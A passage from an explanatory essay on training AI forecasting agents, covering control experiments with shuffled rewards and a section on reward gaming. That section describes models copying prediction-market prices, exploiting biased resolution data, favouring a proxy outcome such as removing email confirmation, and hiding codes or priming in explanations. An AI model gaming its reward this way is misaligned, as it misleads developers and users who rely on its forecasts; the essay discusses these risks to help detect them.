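Training on false consequences made the agent's predictions much worse, but its actions still improved nearly as much as with true ones. Even random rewards produced most of the improvement in actions. All the trained agents considered more alternatives before acting and got stuck in repetitive loops much less often. The agent trained on true observations had the best success rate on a single attempt, but it did worse than the other two trained agents when Che and colleagues removed the list of permitted actions.

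These experiments mainly used one small model from 2024, and predicting what happens when someone opens a microwave is very different from forecasting an election. Still, the method deserves wider use. Comparing a model only before and after training doesn't show whether the model learned anything from the outcomes. A developer can test this by training a second copy on shuffled outcomes, which serves as a control, as a donor explanation does when testers measure uplift. FutureWorld compares its trained models with untrained ones but lacks this control.

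### Gaming the reward

Even with a proper scoring rule, a model can improve its score in ways developers didn't intend, and it will learn to do so in training if that is easier than forecasting.

The simplest is to copy. FutureWorld's agents may look up prediction markets, so a small model could learn to find the market price and repeat it. One might try to prevent this by rewarding only the improvement over the market:

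reward = (market's squared error) − (model's squared error)

Subtracting the market's error doesn't help in training. That error is the same whatever the model forecasts, so the difference in reward between any two forecasts is unchanged. Uplift over the market is informative on a leaderboard, but during training developers have to hide the market price from the model.

Discarding unresolved questions can also distort what a model learns. Suppose 100 events each have a 40% chance, and every event that happens is reported by the next evening. If only half of the non-events are confirmed by then, the training data will contain 40 yeses and 30 noes. The model would then earn the highest reward by forecasting 57%, although the true chance is 40%. FutureWorld's developers suggest checking unresolved questions again on later days as future work, which could reduce this risk.

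Sometimes the measured outcome is a poor substitute for what people want. In Park and Choi's experiment, the simulator rewarded the agent for removing the step in which new users confirm their email address, because more visitors then signed up. The AI judge could only read the page, but it was arguably right to reject this edit on the grounds that it would fill the service with unverified accounts.

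Rewarding a model for the uplift from its written explanations would also encourage priming and hidden codes. Developers could check for these by measuring uplift with forecasters not used in training.

Simulated worlds like those of Lee and colleagues would avoid several of these problems. They have no market price to copy, every question resolves immediately, and the reward can depend on the true probability rather than one lucky or unlucky outcome. But a model might learn only the rules of the simulator. In the city game, models that knew more about how the program worked made better forecasts on questions of moderate probability, even after the researchers controlled for the models' general ability.

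Nobody has yet shown that training in these simulations improves forecasts of real events. Lee and colleagues did find that models make a similar error when forecasting both, which is encouraging. When forecasting far ahead in the strategy game, models gave figures that the outcome should have exceeded at most 25% of the time, but it exceeded them 56% of the time. For historical measles cases in American states, forecast 20 weeks ahead, it exceeded them 82% of the time. However, the measles test included only seasons with sizeable outbreaks and began each forecast before the peak. Forecasters who didn't know this were likely to guess too low, so the similarity may be partly due to how the researchers chose the cases.
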